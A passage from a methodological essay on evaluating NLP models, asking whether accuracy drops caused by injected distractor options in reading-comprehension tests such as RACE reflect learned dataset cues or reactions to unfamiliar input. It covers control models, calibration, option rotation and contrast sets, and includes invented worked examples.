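Even when the cause of an error is in the data, models trained on that data may fail on different examples. Emelin and colleagues added adjectives to sentences to provoke mistranslations, and compared which alterations succeeded against models trained on the same corpus. For two models with different architectures, only 6% to 18% of the altered sentences that succeeded against at least one model succeeded against both. For two models that differed only in their random starting weights, the figure was 25% for subtitles and 12% for news. That overlap is small for models with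 the same design and data, although chance would also give a low figure (about 5% if each model failed on a random tenth of the sentences).

In Jia and Liang's results, how well a failure transfers between models also depends on the type of test. AddSent sentences chosen to fool one model reduced the other models to an average score of 36, compared with 31 for the targeted models. AddAny's gibberish reduced the others to 51, compared with 7 for the targeted models. All these models were trained on SQuAD, so shared training data alone does not determine whether a failure transfers.

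To find the cause, a tester would have to vary the possible causes separately. One could take a single architecture, pre-train it on two different collections of text, fine-tune each version on RACE and on another multiple-choice dataset, and inject the same options into the same questions. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of correlations between the resulting models:

| Explanation | Only pre-training differs | Only fine-tuning data differ | Both differ |
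|---|---|---|---|
| Cues in the fine-tuning data | High | Low | Low |
| Pre-training | Low | High | Low |
| A common reaction to odd input | High | High | High |

Emelin and colleagues trained each architecture on two corpora, so they had the models needed for part of this comparison, but they report overlaps only between models trained on the same corpus.

Two precautions would make the result easier to interpret. First, the tester should also train the same model twice on the same data with different random starting weights, to see how high the correlation is when only those weights differ. Second, the tester could use Gardner and colleagues' test to find phrases that are right unusually often in one dataset but not in the other. The second dataset may contain the same cues as RACE, since exam writers everywhere use "all of the above", and a high correlation would then not count against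 a cause in the data. If each model prefers the phrases that were right in its own fine-tuning data, neither pre-training nor the oddness of the input can easily explain that preference.

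## Does a fall in accuracy reveal a learned preference or a reaction to unfamiliar input?

A RACE model that picks a proverb as the answer to a question about quantum computing may have learned to prefer such wording from cues in RACE. But none of its training questions contained an option written for a different passage, so the proverb's high score may only be a reaction to unfamiliar input.

### What training leaves open

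Fine-tuning on RACE adjusts a model so that the right option scores higher than three wrong options written for the same passage. Developers normally do this by minimising a quantity called the loss, which for one question is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_{\text{right}}}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+e^{s_4}}$$

where $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the scores of the four options and $s_{\text{right}}$ is the score of the right one. If the right option scores 3 and the others score 1, the loss is 0.34. Raising the right option's score to 4 lowers the loss to 0.14.

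The loss formula contains no score for an option from another passage. Suppose two models give identical scores to all the original options, but one scores every proverb from another passage at −10 and the other at +10. Their losses are the same, so fine-tuning does not directly favor either model. When a model scores a proverb from another passage, it is extrapolating, or applying a rule fitted to one kind of input to a different kind.

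A model can extrapolate well to unfamiliar options. Some original wrong options probably make claims that the passage doesn't support, and a model that has learned to reject those may reject a proverb for the same reason. Lin and colleagues' figures for RoBERTa-base fit this idea. Before fine-tuning, a random irrelevant option beat all four original options on 35.5% of questions on average, and after fine-tuning on only 5.7%. The figure for ALBERT-base fell from 14.8% to 7.0%, while the figure for BERT-base rose slightly, from 5.2% to 7.1%. The final values matter more than the changes, because the starting values depend partly on random weights. The models had learned to reject most irrelevant options without training on any, but the loss doesn't rule out exceptions such as the magnets.

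### Three models that fail the same test

Three invented models show why the injection test alone cannot identify the cause of a failure. Each model first scores the options for relevance, giving 3 to the right option, 1 to each original wrong option and 0 to an injected option. It then adds a bonus of 4 to certain options. Suppose that the word "not" is a cue in the training data.

- Model A adds the bonus to any option that contains the cue.
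- Model B adds it to any option from another passage, with or without the cue.
- Model C adds it only to options that contain the cue and also come from another passage.

The tester now injects "not strictly stuck to", one of the 20 magnets of Lin and colleagues, into questions whose original options don't contain "not". All three models give it a score of 4, which beats the right option's 3. They have the same interference score and the same accuracy under attack. They differ only on other items, as the table shows by comparing the score of the tempting option with the right option's 3:

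| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected option with the cue | 4 (model fails) | 4 (model fails) | 4 (model fails) |
| Injected option without the cue | 0 (model succeeds) | 4 (model fails) | 0 (model succeeds) |
| Ordinary question whose wrong option has the cue | 5 (model fails) | 1 (model succeeds) | 1 (model succeeds) |

Only model A makes mistakes on an ordinary exam. Models B and C also have the same training loss as a model with no bonus, so neither training nor an ordinary test could reveal that anything was wrong with them.

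Model C is the easiest to misread, because it reacts to injected options exactly as model A does, as long as the original options lack the cue. A model could come to behave roughly like C if it learned to give cautiously worded options extra weight unless the passage contradicts them. The passage contradicts many of the original wrong options, so cautious wording would seldom help them. A proverb injected from elsewhere contradicts nothing in the passage, so it would keep the full advantage. The model would have learned a real cue from the data, but the injection test would greatly exaggerate the cue's effect on its ordinary answers.

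Even model A doesn't get its correct answers from the cue. Its relevance scores already rank the right option first on every question, so the bonus never corrects an answer and sometimes makes a correct one wrong. The preference claim is therefore true of model A and the source claim may be true, but the reliance claim is false.

The test can also miss a learned preference. If the right option contains "not", model A gives it a score of 7 and doesn't choose the injected option, while models B and C still fail. Model A then looks the most robust of the three even though it follows the cue, because the tester has left the original cues in place. Similarly, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) point out in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* that a test set designed to penalise one known cue may still contain cues its designers didn't think of, in which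 case it unfairly penalises models that ignore them.

### What the RACE results rule out

The RACE models are clearly unlike model B, for which every foreign option would have an interference score of 1. Random options average only 6% to 7%, so the RACE models can have at most a slight general preference for foreign material. A magnet's wording must therefore be at least part of what attracts them.

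The results also rule out random confusion, since guessing alone would not have put five of the six models below 25% under "A, B and C". These models score each option separately, so only the injected option's score could be noise. If that noise were centred on the average score of the original options, the injected option would outscore the right one no more than about half the time on questions the model had been getting right. Each model would therefore keep at least half of its ordinary accuracy, but all six fell below that level.

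This shows that the models tended to choose "A, B and C", but not that they learned to do so from a cue, because extrapolation can produce errors that are just as systematic. Suppose someone fits a straight line to the heights of children between the ages of 5 and 10, who grow about 6 centimetres a year. The line predicts that a 40-year-old will be more than three metres tall. It overestimates the height of every 40-year-old, even though the children's measurements were accurate. Similarly, models A and C would both score zero on the questions in the example, far below chance.

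"A, B and C" is also more familiar than most injected options. Exam writers can attach it to any passage, and the pool of injected options shows that RACE contains similar phrases. The models had almost certainly seen such options with many different passages during training, so unfamiliarity is a relatively poor explanation for the largest falls in accuracy. It better explains the effect of the sentence about the movie, which refers to a particular passage, but all six models stayed above 25% with that sentence. The argument from below-chance accuracy therefore works only for the type of option where unfamiliarity was least likely to be the cause.

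Fine-tuning changed which irrelevant options scored highly, but this does little to settle whether the model learned a preference or was reacting to unfamiliar input. In the example of the children's heights, fitting the line to a different group of children would also change the prediction for a 40-year-old.

### A control model that never saw the cue

A tester can measure a reaction to unfamiliar input directly by taking a model that had no chance to learn the suspected cue and adding that cue to its test items. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) ran this control in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, using networks trained to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs.

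Boland and colleagues planted three artificial cues in the training images: faint noise across the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, and a small square whose place varied. Each cue matched the diagnosis perfectly in the training images but appeared equally often with both diagnoses in the test images. For comparison, they trained a network on the original images and tested it on the same altered test images.

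They measured performance by AUC, which is the probability that a network gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUC on clean test images, followed by the AUC on test images with the cue:

| Images and cue | Trained without the cue | Trained with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 0.754 → 0.709 | 0.491 → 0.489 |
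| X-rays, fixed square | 0.754 → 0.755 | 0.599 → 0.533 |
| X-rays, moving square | 0.754 → 0.752 | 0.704 → 0.554 |
| Skin, noise | 0.811 → 0.749 | 0.498 → 0.521 |
| Skin, fixed square | 0.811 → 0.809 | 0.672 → 0.600 |
| Skin, moving square | 0.811 → 0.808 | 0.745 → 0.612 |

The squares lowered the control networks' performance by at most 0.003. The network trained with moving squares lost 0.150 on X-rays with such squares, so it must have learned to use them, because the drop cannot be a reaction to unfamiliar squares.

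Noise, by contrast, lowered the AUC of the control networks by 0.045 on X-rays and 0.062 on skin images, although noise was never correlated with a diagnosis in their training data. Without the control, a tester might easily have attributed losses of this size to a shortcut.

A second measure is even more misleading. Boland and colleagues measured bias as the gap between how often a network detected disease with the cue present and with it absent. For noise on skin images, the gap was 0.409 in the control network, but 0.253 and 0.274 in networks trained on images where the noise matched the diagnosis 75% and 85% of the time. By this measure alone, the control network would be the most biased of the three, although its training images never contained the cue. One likely reason is that noise was unfamiliar only to the control network, since the other two had been trained on many noisy images.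 The problem was specific to noise on skin images. For noise on X-rays, the control network's gap was 0.131, against 0.445 in the network trained at 75%.

Unfamiliar input may not fully explain the control network's drop in performance either. Boland and colleagues suspect that the noise destroyed fine texture that the networks needed for the diagnosis. A drop in performance can therefore have at least three causes: a learned cue, unfamiliar input, or the loss of useful information.

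The RACE attack largely avoids the loss of information because it leaves the passage, the question and the right option in place. But it lacks the control, whose equivalent here would be a model trained to answer exam questions on data where phrases like the magnets were right no more often than other options. If that model chose the magnets as often as the RACE models did, cues in RACE could not explain the RACE models' choices.

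### The same problem when testers delete part of the input

Researchers met this difficulty earlier in work on feature importance. A feature importance method rates how much each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to a model's answer. To check the ratings, a tester deletes the highest-rated parts and measures how far accuracy falls. A large fall is meant to show that the model relied on those parts, but it may also occur because a photograph with most of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything the model trained on.

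Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy falls when the input is unfamiliar. They took a network that labels 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%, so the altered photographs still contained enough information for that score. About 13 points of the 76-point fall were therefore unavoidable for a network of this design, and most of the rest came from the mismatch between training and test images.

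They also built a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features carried information about the answer, and deleted the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, as if those 12 features had been important. With retraining, it didn't drop until they started deleting the informative features.

A drawback of retraining, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is a different model from the one whose ratings they wanted to check. It may use pixels that the original network ignored. The 63.53% accuracy shows how much usable information the pictures still contained, but it is weak evidence of how much of that information the original network had been using.

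Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance ratings before deciding which pixels to delete. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet in 76 of 81 comparisons it led to lower accuracy after retraining, which Hooker and colleagues' benchmark treats as a sign of better ratings. This is probably because blurred ratings remove connected patches instead of scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, the retrained network's accuracy was 28% after deleting a randomly placed rectangle that covered half of each picture, but 71% after deleting half of the pixels at random. Neither deletion used any information about the model, so even a fall that survives retraining may reflect the shape of the deletion.

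Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the problem is usually framed wrongly. For a single trained model, they say, the cause of the drop is not in doubt, because someone replaced part of the input and this changed the model's output. Asking how the model would have reacted if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

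This is correct, and it also applies to the injection test. But the RACE models did give "A, B and C" higher scores than the right answers, even if the input was unfamiliar, so the claim that they preferred it still holds.

Hase and colleagues worry about how people interpret importance ratings. People expect a rating to reflect what a model learned from data about which features count as evidence. But the model's reaction to an input that never occurred in the data depends heavily on other things, such as the design of the network and the random numbers it started from. In their example, a model is trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a placeholder for a missing word. The placeholder never appeared in this training, so the model cannot have learned from the data how to classify it, yet every importance rating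 depends on the model's output for it.

Treating magnets as evidence of bias in RACE risks a milder form of the same mistake. The placeholder has no meaning, whereas a proverb consists of ordinary words that the model has seen in many training questions, so the data must have some influence on the proverb's score. The models' random starting weights seem to matter little here. If they largely determined the magnets, separately trained models would have different ones, but interference scores correlate at about 0.76 between models. The magnets could still come from the networks' design and pre-training, which the six models largely share.

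Hase and colleagues propose training models on altered inputs to make them familiar. They added a copy of each training example with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, and raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points. Much of the original drop in accuracy on such inputs had therefore occurred because the models had not been trained on them.

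The extra training also made it harder to find deletions that sharply lowered the model's confidence. In one experiment, a program tried random deletions and kept the one that most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the chosen deletions lowered confidence by about 56 percentage points in ordinary models, but by only 32 in models with the extra training. Hase and colleagues argue that this is because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme. The same problem may affect the magnets, because Lin and colleagues found them by searching 8,372 foreign options for the most extreme reactions.

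### Did the model have a fair chance to learn?

Another approach is to ask what a model could have learned from its training data. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, call a test fair only if the training data are sufficient for the generalisation the test requires. Otherwise, a failure may come from a gap in the data that no model could have overcome.

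Their formal definition divides a task into small steps, each of which turns certain inputs into an output. The training data are fair if they show every step with every input it can receive. For example, there are eight sentences of the form "if P then Q" in which P is either true or false, and Q is true or false and may also be negated. A learner must learn what negation does to "true" and to "false", and what "if ... then" does with each of the four combinations of truth values. Four well-chosen sentences cover all of this if the learner also sees the result of each step, so a test on the other four is fair. If no training sentence negated "true", the learner could only guess the result, and the test would be unfair.

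Geiger and colleagues built a fair test of natural language inference from artificial sentences about, for instance, tall kids kicking rocks. Four standard networks scored between 47% and 54%, where guessing would give 33%. Two networks whose structure matched the steps of the task scored 80% and 90%. The test counts its data as sufficient if a learner that already knows how the task divides into steps could solve the task from them. By that definition, the low scores are the fault of the standard networks and not the data, but those networks didn't have that knowledge built in.

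Whether the RACE test is fair in this sense depends on how we divide the task. If we treat ranking options written for the passage and rejecting options that were not as separate abilities, the test is unfair, because RACE gives no examples of the second. If we treat the task as a single step of checking whether the passage supports an option, the test might be fair, because every original wrong option about something the passage never mentions would be practice for rejecting a proverb.

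Researchers could make progress on this by sampling RACE training questions and counting how many wrong options concern matters absent from the passage. If such options are common, the models had the data they needed to learn to reject unsupported statements. If almost every wrong option twists something in the passage, the models had little chance to learn this, and their failures are weaker evidence against them.

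### Is ignoring irrelevant material part of the task?

A defender of the injection test could reply that the cause of the fall doesn't matter, because a competent reader ignores irrelevant material. Lin and colleagues say of their irrelevant options that "an ideal model should never select them as answers". The people in their control had presumably never practised rejecting options from other passages, yet they rejected them almost every time. Likewise, a hospital that uses software to detect collapsed lungs will want it to cope with noisy images, whether or not noise was a cue in the training data.

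This is a good reply if the test is meant to measure robustness. A model that answers a question about quantum computing with "misfortune may be an actual blessing" has made a mistake, even if unfair training data may excuse its developers, and a tester can simply report how often such mistakes happen.

The reply doesn't show that a model uses shortcuts, because a shortcut is an explanation of how a model gets ordinary questions right. Model B answers every ordinary question correctly without using any cue, yet fails every injection test. The right fix also depends on the explanation. Rewriting biased training questions could fix model A, but it wouldn't help model B, which reacts to foreign options that its training questions never contained. Model B would need training questions that include such options.

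It is more accurate to say that RACE never tests whether a model can reject options that weren't written for the passage than to say that model B takes a shortcut. The defender could still call it a shortcut, because every option in RACE was written for its passage, so a model can skip the check for relevance without losing marks, and it fails once that regularity disappears. This fits the general idea of a rule that works on one dataset and not elsewhere. But a cue has to predict which answer is right, and having been written for the passage can't do that, because all four options share it. Nor does the untested ability inflate the score. Model B's marks on RACE fairly measure how well it chooses among options written for the passage, whereas they would overstate that ability if the model relied on a cue.

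## Which comparisons at test time separate the two?

Without retraining the model, a tester can learn a lot about why it picks an injected option. The simplest way is to vary the cue and the option's origin separately, so that some injected options lack the cue and some options written for the passage contain it.

### Crossing the cue with the origin of the option

Suppose the suspected cue is the word "not". The tester takes a set of questions and replaces one wrong option in each with four substitutes in turn. Two are wrong answers written for that passage, one with "not" and one without. The other two come from other passages, again one with "not" and one without. The tester then notes the selection rate, which is the share of questions on which the model picks the substitute. The rates in this table are invented:

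| Origin of the option | With "not" | Without "not" | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| This passage | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| Another passage | 26% | 6% | 20 points |

The cue effect in each row is the selection rate *r* with the cue minus the rate without it, and *D* is the difference between the two effects:

$$E_{\text{this}} = r_{\text{this, cue}} - r_{\text{this, no cue}}$$

$$E_{\text{other}} = r_{\text{other, cue}} - r_{\text{other, no cue}}$$

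$$D = E_{\text{other}} - E_{\text{this}}$$

Here *D* is 12 points. The 8-point effect in the first row comes from options like those the model trained on, so unfamiliar input is a poor explanation for it. A tester who injected only foreign options would have seen the 20-point effect in the second row and overestimated the cue's effect on ordinary questions. Without "not", the model picks foreign options less often than ordinary ones, so it does not favor foreign options in general. Of the three invented models described earlier, A would show a cue effect in both rows, B in neither and C only in the second.

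The tester needs many questions, because *D* combines the sampling error of four rates. With 1,000 separate questions behind each rate, the standard error of *D* would be about 2.2 points, and a difference of 12 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. With 100 questions per rate, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the same difference would be weak evidence.

Selection rates can also mislead, because the model picks a wrong option only if it outscores the right one. Suppose the right option scores 3, an ordinary wrong option 1 and a foreign option 0, and the model adds 2.5 to any option that contains "not". With "not" added, the ordinary option scores 3.5 and is selected, but the foreign one scores only 2.5 and is not. The selection rates therefore show a cue effect only for the ordinary option, although both get the same bonus. If the model scores each option separately,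 as the RACE models do, the tester should also compare average scores.

The design doesn't work for the option "A, B and C", because it suits any passage equally well. For such options, it is more useful to check whether the model could have judged them at all. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) tested four language models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. On the 78 questions with an option like "all of the above", the models did 12 to 23 percentage points worse when they rated each option alone than when they saw the whole list. This fits the suspicion that scoring options separately explains part of the RACE models' failures on these options.

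### What to match

The comparison within a row is reliable only to the extent that its two options match in everything but the feature being tested. If the options with "not" are also longer, the tester may be measuring a preference for length. Lin and colleagues did not match options this way, so their magnets may differ from other foreign options in many ways.

Length is easy to match by counting words. Fluency takes more care, because an option should complete the question grammatically. For example, "misfortune may be an actual blessing" doesn't fit after "According to the text, quantum computing". Topic distance matters too, since a foreign option about computers is more tempting for this question than one about the Ming dynasty. A simple measure of topic distance is the share of the option's nouns and verbs that also occur in the passage.

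A language model can provide a rougher measure of how unusual the whole input is. The tester has it compute the average log-probability of the option's *m* words, given the passage, the question and the words so far:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(w_t \mid \text{passage, question}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Two options with a similar $\ell$ are about equally likely under that language model, but not necessarily under the tested model, which may have trained on different text.

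The tester should make these matches within each row. If the tester also matched topic distance between rows, the foreign options would have to be about the same things as the passage, so they would hardly be foreign. *D* therefore shows that the cue works differently in foreign options, but not which aspect of their foreignness causes the difference.

A minimal edit gives the closest match, but it can change the answer. Changing the wrong option "can make computers run by themselves" to "cannot make computers run by themselves" may make it true, so people have to check every edited option. No match is complete, because two different strings always differ in some way the tester hasn't measured. A sensible precaution is to repeat the comparison with several wordings and to distrust an effect that appears with only one.

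The options without the cue matter because current models also react to changes that carry no cue. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The most harmful change to the spelling or spacing of words lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The most harmful change to the spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for these two models but by 21.6 for the small Llama 3.1 8B, although a line break seems unlikely to predict which option is right. A typical change in either group does less harm.

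### Measuring the option prior by recentring

Another approach is to estimate the option prior itself. For a model that scores options separately, a natural estimate is the option's average score over many questions. Recentring subtracts this average from the option's score on each question. If $s_{i,k}$ is the score of answer *k* on item *i*, and there are *M* items, the recentred score is

$$s'_{i,k} = s_{i,k} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_{m,k}$$

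An option keeps its advantage only if it scores unusually highly on a particular question, rather than highly everywhere. In RACE, however, nearly every option belongs to a single passage, so its average score has to come from unrelated passages and includes any effect of that mismatch. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) applies the same idea to language inference by pairing a hypothesis with randomly chosen premises, but does so to train models against preferences that ignore the premise.

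This difficulty disappears when every item has the same possible answers. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, recentre the scores of language models on such tasks, using nothing but the test items themselves. Suppose a model must label three film reviews and gives these invented scores:

| Review | Positive | Negative | Recentred positive | Recentred negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
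| 1 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The model first labels all three reviews positive, but after recentring it labels only the first one positive. This is an improvement if the model leans towards "positive", but if all three reviews are positive, recentring makes two right answers wrong. The average reflects both the model's preference and the evidence in the reviews, and separating them requires knowing how common each answer should be.

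### Calibration with blank input

The obvious way to remove the evidence is to give the model an item with no content. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) did this with GPT-3, a language model that can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. One prompt contained a negative and a positive film review with their labels, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%.

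To correct for this, they divide the probability of each answer by its probability on the blank input. In matrix form, with $\hat{\mathbf{p}}$ for the model's probabilities on an item and $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_{\text{cf}}$ for those on the content-free input,

$$\hat{\mathbf{q}} = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\hat{\mathbf{p}}), \qquad \mathbf{W} = \text{diag}(\hat{\mathbf{p}}_{\text{cf}})^{-1}$$

The softmax turns the results back into probabilities without changing their order. Suppose a review gets 58% for "positive" and 42% for "negative" (invented figures). The quotients are 0.58/0.618 ≈ 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 ≈ 1.10, so the corrected label is negative. Zhao and colleagues report that calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, so the blank input must have revealed a real preference in at least some of their tasks.

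But "N/A" is unusual as a film review. A model's response to it may be as much a reaction to unfamiliar input as its response to a proverb about misfortune, so measuring bias with "N/A" has the same problem as the injection test. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) warns that meaningless inputs may be rare in pre-training text, which could make calibration unstable.

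Blank input isn't always free of content either. Zhou and colleagues looked at a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both the sentence and the question were "N/A", the model leaned towards yes, probably because they were identical. Calibrating with either "N/A" or random words left the model biased towards yes on this task.

Zhao and colleagues averaged over three blank inputs, which reduces the effect of each input's peculiarities but not of any reaction the model has to all three. A better check is to compare the estimate from blank inputs with one from recentring on ordinary items with balanced answers. The two methods have different weaknesses, so agreement between them would be fairly good evidence of a real preference.

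### Moving the options around

Language models that see a lettered list can also favour a letter or a position. A tester who always injects the magnet at C cannot tell a preference for the magnet from a preference for C.

The remedy is to ask each question several times, rotating the options so that each appears once at every letter. A model that goes by content will choose the same option wherever it appears, whereas a model that goes by letter will keep choosing C, whichever option is there. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found large effects of this kind in 20 models. One of them, llama-30B, scored 68.2% on MMLU when the right answer was always at A and 41.2% when it was always at D.

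Zheng and colleagues separate the two preferences by assuming that the probability of a letter is proportional to a prior for the letter times a preference for the option it labels:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option at that letter})$$

A full rotation pairs every letter once with every option. The options therefore contribute equally to each letter's average log-probability over the rotation, and any remaining differences between letters come from the prior.

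In an invented example, a model answers a question with two options, X and Y. When X is labelled A, the model gives A a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. When Y is labelled A, it gives A 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The square root of the product of these odds is about 1.63. These are the odds that the model favours A whatever it labels, equivalent to a prior of 62%. The square root of the first odds divided by the second is about 2.45. These are the odds for X at either letter, equivalent to 71%. All the inputs are ordinary questions with their options reordered, so this measurement is much more natural than one that uses "N/A".

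Rotation alone doesn't show whether the model prefers the letter C or the third place in the list. Zheng and colleagues tested this by shuffling the letters, for example to B, D, A, C, and by removing them. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters of the right answer. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points with the normal list, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. The letters thus caused most of the bias in this model, though some other models kept a marked bias without them. Removing the letters also changed the method of answering, because models then wrote out the option or rated its text, so the drop in bias may not be due to the letters alone.

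More recent models still show such preferences. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 versions of open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. On questions with at least three options, average accuracy varied by 16.7 percentage points depending on which letter held the right answer. Dividing out the letter prior reduced the variation to 9.6 points but hardly changed how many answers switched when the options moved. Answers switched mostly when the model gave its top two options similar probabilities, so many switches probably reflect uncertainty rather than a preference for a letter.

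Hanna and Feng found the same distinction in Claude Haiku 4.5. It changed its answer on 22.5% of MMLU questions when the options were rotated, yet its accuracy was almost equal wherever the correct answer appeared, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B changed 54.7% of its answers and had a standard deviation of 5.6 points. A high rate of changed answers is therefore weak evidence for the preference claim until one knows whether the changes favor the same position.

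The strongest models of 2025 seem to be more stable. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a test on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam, in which shuffling the options changed 0.5% to 6.2% of leading models' answers and 25% to 30% of small models' answers. But GPT-5 got about 98.8% right in each order. A changed answer is wrong in at least one order, and GPT-5 made only about 25 mistakes across the two orders, so at most 2.4% of its answers could have changed. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a study by Tamba that detected a position bias only in models with a base accuracy of roughly 60% to 95%. A strong model may therefore still have a preference that doesn't show on questions it finds easy, and a tester would need harder questions to detect it.

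The result also depends on how the tester reads the answer. Many of these tests count the letter that the model rates most probable as its first word, although the model might have written something else. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares these letters with the written answers, and *Bits or permutations?* reports that where the two disagreed, the written answers were less sensitive to the order of the options.

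### Ordinary questions in which the cue misleads

The most realistic test uses questions from the ordinary test set in which a wrong option contains the cue and the right option doesn't. The tester compares how often the model picks the wrong option with the cue and how often it picks similar wrong options without it. This amounts to the first row of the crossed design, but with options written by exam writers instead of injected distractors.

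A strong cue rarely marks a wrong answer, so few test questions can reveal a model that follows it blindly. In the invented example from the beginning, "all of the above" is wrong in only 10 RACE test questions. If the model picks it in 6 of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from 26% to 88%. The training set may contain more such questions, but the model has already learned their answers.

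Natural questions can also differ in difficulty. Exam writers may use "all of the above" as a wrong option mainly when several statements look plausible, and a model could then choose it because the question is hard. Matching helps here too, though 10 questions allow few matches.

### Editing a question so that the answer changes

When the data contain too few misleading questions, people can write them. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had researchers edit test items slightly, usually in ways that changed the right answer. A contrast set is a group of such near-identical items. One original text describes a man as a "dissolute alcoholic", and the model must judge whether he is likely to drink "every other night". The edited text says he keeps very healthy habits, which makes the same answer unlikely.

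This kind of edit works well for testing an option prior because the answer's wording stays the same while its correctness changes. A model that judges "every other night" without using the text will give the same verdict both times and get one of the two items wrong. In RACE, a tester could edit the passage so that a different original option becomes correct. All the options would still belong to the passage, so none would look foreign.

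Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. They edited the test items without looking at any model's answers, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. The models of the time scored 5 to 26 points lower on the edited items than on the original tests. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, and scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items. They recommend reporting consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original.

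Consistency, the share of examples a model gets right in both versions, can't be higher than its accuracy on either version, so it needs a baseline. On film reviews, a model scored 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the edited reviews. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right about 79% of the time. Its actual consistency was 77.8%, so there is little sign that the model repeats its answer regardless of the edit.

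A program that analyses sentence structure looks much worse by this standard. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The program got 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones right. If its errors on the two sets were unrelated, its consistency would be about 30%, but it was 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the program mostly attached the phrase according to the words before it, regardless of the phrase's own wording.

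Contrast sets have remained difficult for some later models. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with Flan-T5-11B, a language model that had been trained on most of the datasets. Its consistency was higher than the earlier models' on several datasets, but still well below its ordinary scores.

A failure on a contrast set does not alone identify a cue. Some edits to reading questions added reasoning steps, so a model could fail them just because they were harder. To test a particular cue, an edit has to leave the cue in place and change only whether it points to the right answer. Editing is slow, at one to three minutes for most items (17 to 50 hours per thousand) and about 15 minutes for sentence-structure items. Good results are also less informative than bad ones, as Gardner and colleagues point out,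 because no one can write every possible edit.

### From a preference to its source

The claim that a model prefers options containing "not" is well supported if the model favours them among well-matched options written for the passage, and still does so when the editor makes them wrong. Unfamiliar input can't explain that result.

A claim about where a preference came from needs more evidence, because the same kind of preference can arise in several ways. On a dataset with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and Zhao and colleagues found that it tended to favour topics whose names are common on the web. It also favoured labels that came late in the prompt. Neither preference required training on the dataset. Preferences for particular answer letters are harder still to trace. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among models of different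 sizes trained on the same data, though one might expect a shared pattern if the preferences came from some letters being right more often in that data.

The tester therefore has to count how often options with "not" are right in the RACE training set and apply the statistical test from *Competency Problems*. Testing many phrases is better still, including some that are right less than one time in four. If the model favours phrases that are right more often than that and avoids those that are right less often, in proportion to the counts, the source claim becomes quite plausible. Some doubt would remain, because the model could have learned a preference for cautious statements from general text before it saw any exam questions.

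## What can be learned by changing the training data?

A model that favours options with "not" may have learned to do so from RACE or from general text. The most direct way to find out is to change how often such options are right in the RACE training questions, retrain the model, and see whether the preference changes too. This gives the strongest evidence for the source claim because the tester changes the cue but keeps the pre-training and the network's design the same, so neither can explain a change in the preference.

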